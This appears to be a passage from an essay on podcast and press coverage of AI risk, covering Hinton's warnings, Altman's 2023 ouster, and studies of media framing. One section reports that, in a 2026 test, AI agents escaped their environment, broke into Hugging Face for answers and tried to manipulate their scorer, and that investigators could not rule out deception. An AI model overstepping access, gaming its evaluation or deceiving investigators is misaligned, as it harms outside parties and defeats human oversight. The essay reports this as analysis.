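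Hinton's warning is the hardest to explain as marketing. He replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely, which didn't fit a conspiracy of big technology companies. That was a fair answer, but he later weakened it in Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, where he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". He left partly because he was 75 and could no longer program well, though leaving also made it easier to talk about the risks. He didn't leave in protest, and said at the time that Google had behaved responsibly and that he could now praise it more credibly.

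So his departure shows less courage than some admirers supposed, but it removed the most obvious financial reason to help Google. He may have had other motives for speaking out, since warning that your invention could end humanity also makes it sound important. Most of his critics didn't accuse him of dishonesty. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with him, wrote that Hinton was "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. LeCun thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose if that were restricted.

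### Altman's removal and return

Some of OpenAI's directors may have damaged the company's business in November 2023 because they feared AI, which nobody inside an AI company would do if the fear were only advertising. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, suggesting that he hadn't been candid with it, and brought him back within days. Metz discussed this on The Daily on 22 November, hours after the board's reversal.

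OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board, meant to put society's interests first, controlled a for-profit company that raised money from Microsoft and others. Columbia Journalism Review described growing tension between Altman, who wanted more money to speed up research, and Helen Toner, a director who wanted to move more slowly for fear of creating something dangerous. Toner had co-written a paper that Altman considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its competitor Anthropic, and he reportedly tried to remove her from the board. The directors who turned against Altman included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the two students who had built the 2012 network with Hinton.

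Altman had been raising money on terms that would value OpenAI at nearly $90 billion. More than 700 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and their letter claimed the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". Directors using fear to promote the company would hardly have said that.

But safety may not have been the reason for the dismissal. The board's public complaint was about Altman's candour. Reuters pointed to a research project called Q*, which could reportedly do basic maths, but other sources doubted that it had played any part. The quarrel over Toner's paper was partly a struggle for control of the board. Willison (2023), in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought reporting by *The Atlantic* strongly supported the view that the underlying dispute was between commercial speed and caution. These explanations overlap.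 Directors might have worried about Altman's honesty because they thought the technology was dangerous.

The outcome is clearer than the cause. Toner and Sutskever lost their board seats, Altman returned as chief executive without one, and the new board agreed to investigate what had happened. Benedict Evans, an analyst quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, concluded that an attempt to slow AI down would end up speeding it up. Several directors had been willing to act against the business, but they couldn't hold out against its employees and its largest investor.

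### Roose's return in September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, The Daily released *A.I. Is Outsmarting Its Creators*, with Kevin Roose. The episode notes mention his "dwindling sense of techno-optimism". In December 2022 he had defended ChatGPT against people who sneered at its mistakes. It is unclear from the phrase what had changed his mind, but the news that summer had given him plenty of reason to be less optimistic.

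On 21 July OpenAI (2026) had disclosed that, during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. The known damage was limited. Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) that experts disagreed about whether to say the AI had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said it had cheated to do what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and didn't imply that the model had malicious goals of its own.

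More came out in the week before the episode. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on duty decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both independent of OpenAI, then spent six days on its premises studying what had happened. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, told Sabin for *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) that after the AI agents found the answers, they kept coordinating to try to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. The investigators needed AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in, to get through the mass of records. They didn't think that agent had deceived them but couldn't be sure.

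This is close to what Hinton described in 2023. People gave the systems a narrow goal, and the systems gained unauthorised access and influence to reach it. Metz had been right that ChatGPT couldn't do such things, but by 2026 part of what he had called hypothetical had happened. The incident falls well short of a takeover. The models were trying to get a test result, and OpenAI had removed some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do.

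The incident only partly supports the argument that fear is marketing. In the same announcement, OpenAI called it "unprecedented", referred to its models' "state-of-the-art" abilities and invited security teams to apply for access to them, so the embarrassing admission also partly served as an advertisement. But Hugging Face had found and reported the intrusion before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and outside researchers had examined the records, so the public didn't have to rely on an AI company's word that its product was dangerous, as it usually does.

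## What research shows about press coverage of ChatGPT and its audience

No published study appears to have measured how The Daily covered AI, or whether its episodes changed listeners' minds. Capitani's *On Demand radio news* examines the show's production and storytelling rather than its reporting on AI. Other researchers have analysed newspapers, news websites and television, so their results are only context for The Daily. Most used content analysis, sorting news items by fixed rules and counting what they contain. Their findings differ on whether coverage leaned towards danger or promise, and there is much less evidence on whether it changed what people thought.

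### How much coverage there was

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University counted online stories and television mentions during ChatGPT's first six months, and CJR published the results. Online coverage picked up only in January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to produce content and Microsoft and Google announced their chatbots. Television stations began running stories almost daily at about the same time. Business channels, led by CNBC, covered ChatGPT more than cable news did. The Daily's December episode came before most of the surge, and its two February episodes in the middle of it.

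By spring, chatbots were getting about as much coverage as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price peaked. These story counts measure attention but not tone, since a story about cheating counts the same as one about Microsoft's share price.

Felix Simon, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told CJR that news about a new technology often follows a hype cycle. Expectations rise first, then coverage splits between predictions of apocalypse and of utopia, and after a few months it turns to practical effects and attention cools. If Simon is right, talk of danger and talk of promise grow together, so rising alarm doesn't show that hype has declined. The Daily's episodes follow this order, from a "major breakthrough" in December to Hinton in May and schools in June, but six are too few to confirm a cycle.

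### Did talk of danger increase?

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The articles came from 18 popular English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Daily Mail. The researchers left out the Times because it has a paywall.

The researchers used software to label the "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is the type of situation a word evokes. "Warned", for example, evokes a warning, with a speaker and a topic. They picked out 19 frames connected with danger, such as attacks, weapons and risky situations. These made up 1.76% of all frames before the launch and 2.19% after it.

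The share of danger frames rose by 0.43 percentage points, from 1.76% to 2.19%, a relative increase of about 24%. Their number rose more than ninefold, from 861 to 8,146, mostly because the sites were publishing over six times as many articles about AI. If the share had stayed at 1.76%, the higher volume alone would have produced about 6,500 danger frames, so only about 1,600 came from a change in emphasis. A person who read ten AI articles in each period might hardly have noticed the change in emphasis, but anyone who followed the news would have come across far more talk of danger.

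The percentages also don't show how AI's role in the danger changed. A sentence with a danger frame can be about AI protecting people, for example by detecting fraud. Two coders each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. This increase is stronger evidence of a turn towards alarm than the 24% rise.

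Much of the change came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud and exam cheating, though vague references to AI's dangers also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, a system that could do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%. The sample ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it provides little evidence of how that statement changed the news.

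Ryazanov and colleagues also looked for anthropomorphic language, the subject of Burrell's complaint about the Bing story. The share of sentences containing it fell from 3.22% before ChatGPT to 2.33% after, although the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. Many of the earlier sentences came from a popular type of story about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 60. The coders often disagreed about what counted as anthropomorphic, so this result is less certain than the one about danger.

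### The Times and other newspapers

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) collected 1,682 headlines about AI from the same twelve months, drawn from five national and five regional newspapers in Europe and the United States, including the Times. They built an "AI anxiety" index from nine headline features, including whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it performed a human action, and whether the headline used questions or the future tense. After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 10.59% overall, but it fell by 6.82% in the national papers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones.

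The index fell at the Times and every other national paper except Spain's *El País*, although the Times still had the third-highest score over the whole year. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that papers with experience of covering AI were less likely to sensationalise it. This is plausible, but the regional figure probably exaggerates the contrast. At four of the five regional papers, the index rose by between 16% and 59%, less than it did for the group as a whole. The mix of papers had also changed, because *La Voz de Galicia*, whose coverage was the calmest of the ten, only doubled its number of AI headlines, while the *Manchester Evening News*, whose coverage was the most anxious, published 27 times as many as before.

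The index also differs from a measure of fear, because Sanguinetti and Palomo wanted it to capture exaggerated portrayals of AI as an independent, mysterious being, whether the news was good or bad. The title *Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?* has two of the features they associate with anxiety, AI as the subject and a question mark at the end, regardless of what Roose said in the episode. When they measured positive and negative emotion separately, they found that headlines became more negative after the launch, but positive ones still outnumbered negative ones.

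Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, analysed articles in the Times and *The Wall Street Journal*. Both newspapers most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy, and they attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. These findings don't show whether the coverage leaned towards danger or promise, because an economic effect can be a lost job or a new market.

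Whom reporters quote may matter as much as what they cover. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The articles tended to present industry employees as experts on what the technology could do, and outsiders as sceptics. This imbalance fits the complaint that Subramaniam Vincent, a journalism ethicist, made to CJR that coverage tends to start from what companies say their technology will do. However, a reporter covering OpenAI has to quote the company, and quoting it doesn't mean endorsing it.

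### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers chose to count. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) studied 240 British articles about generative AI from 2023. Positive words appeared in 45.4% and negative words in 29.6%, which suggests favourable coverage. But words about concerns appeared in 71.3% and words about benefits in 46.7%, which suggests the opposite. Journalists often mentioned concerns and benefits together, as in the headline "ChatGPT brings risks along with any rewards". Nearly two-thirds of the articles used words presenting the technology as revolutionary, which could make it sound wonderful or frightening. Misinformation came up in 21.3% and existential threats in 12.1%.

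The two studies also covered different outlets. Ryazanov and colleagues studied free websites, including tabloids, while Sanguinetti and Palomo's national group consisted of prestigious newspapers. So danger could easily have become more prominent on the websites while headlines in the national papers became less sensational. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that most articles made no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's launch, articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones.

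A further difficulty is that news is often negative about everything. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 English-language articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American articles were the most cautionary, with an estimated 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with less than 15% in each of the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects had a 40.8% chance of being negative, so newspapers there were less negative about AI than about other subjects.

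When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. They concluded that general negativity explains most of the gap. But the adjustment may remove too much, because a warning about AI will often itself make an article count as negative.

### Did coverage change what people thought?

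*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) found significant hype in established news outlets and argued that this hype helped lead students to adopt the technology. But the paper relied on a close reading of news texts, which can't show why students started using ChatGPT.

To measure how coverage affects its audience, researchers need to know what people read and what they believed before and afterwards. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) came closer to this by surveying the same Dutch adults repeatedly during 2023 and analysing 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch news outlets. They were looking for a moral panic, a burst of intense public alarm that exaggerates a threat.

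The researchers asked people how many days a week they read each outlet, and multiplied each answer by the number of ChatGPT articles the outlet had published in the four weeks before the survey. For example, if someone read a newspaper five days a week and it had published 20 such articles, it would add 100 to that person's exposure score. To estimate exposure to good or bad news, the researchers also multiplied by the outlet's average tone, from −1 (entirely negative) to +1 (entirely positive). If the newspaper's tone was −0.2, it would add −20.

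Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56% of respondents in January and February to 88% in September and October. News seems to have contributed. Among people who hadn't yet heard of ChatGPT, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. ("High" and "low" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

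People's opinions of ChatGPT's effect on society didn't measurably shift toward the tone of their usual news outlets. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average was 3.58 at the start of the year and 3.59 in the autumn, slightly on the pessimistic side. In the news, the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell and the share of neutral ones rose, roughly as Simon's account of the hype cycle would predict. Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a moral panic in the press or among the public.

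This is good evidence that the general tone of Dutch newspapers and news sites had no large effect, but weaker evidence that news coverage had no effect at all. The researchers didn't know which articles anyone had read, and asked about reading habits only once, at the start. Tone hardly changed during the year, which made any influence harder to detect. The number of respondents in the analysis also fell from 1,212 to 750, and being asked about ChatGPT several times may have made people more aware of it. The researchers didn't analyse the content of podcasts, so the study can't show how half an hour with a trusted host affects a listener's opinion.

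### From newspaper text to conversation

The newspaper and the podcast overlap somewhat because Cade Metz brought his newspaper reporting on AI to The Daily. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Metz had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles about AI from four outlets over 11 years. An analysis of written articles can't show which parts of his reporting he chose to discuss on the podcast or how he answered a host's questions.

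The usual methods also work badly on speech. Ryazanov and colleagues counted only sentences that named AI or ChatGPT. In conversation, people name a thing once and then call it "it", so the same rule would miss much of what Roose said about Sydney. Word counts can also misclassify reassurance as alarm. When Metz assured Terry Gross that ChatGPT couldn't destroy the world, he used a word that would probably count as a danger frame. Print has this problem too, but it is worse in interviews, where a host may raise a frightening idea so that the guest can reject it.

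*Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists who had appeared on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The two groups disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen, and much less about morals. The same approach could work on The Daily's transcripts, although the show usually has one guest and so would offer fewer opposing arguments to compare.
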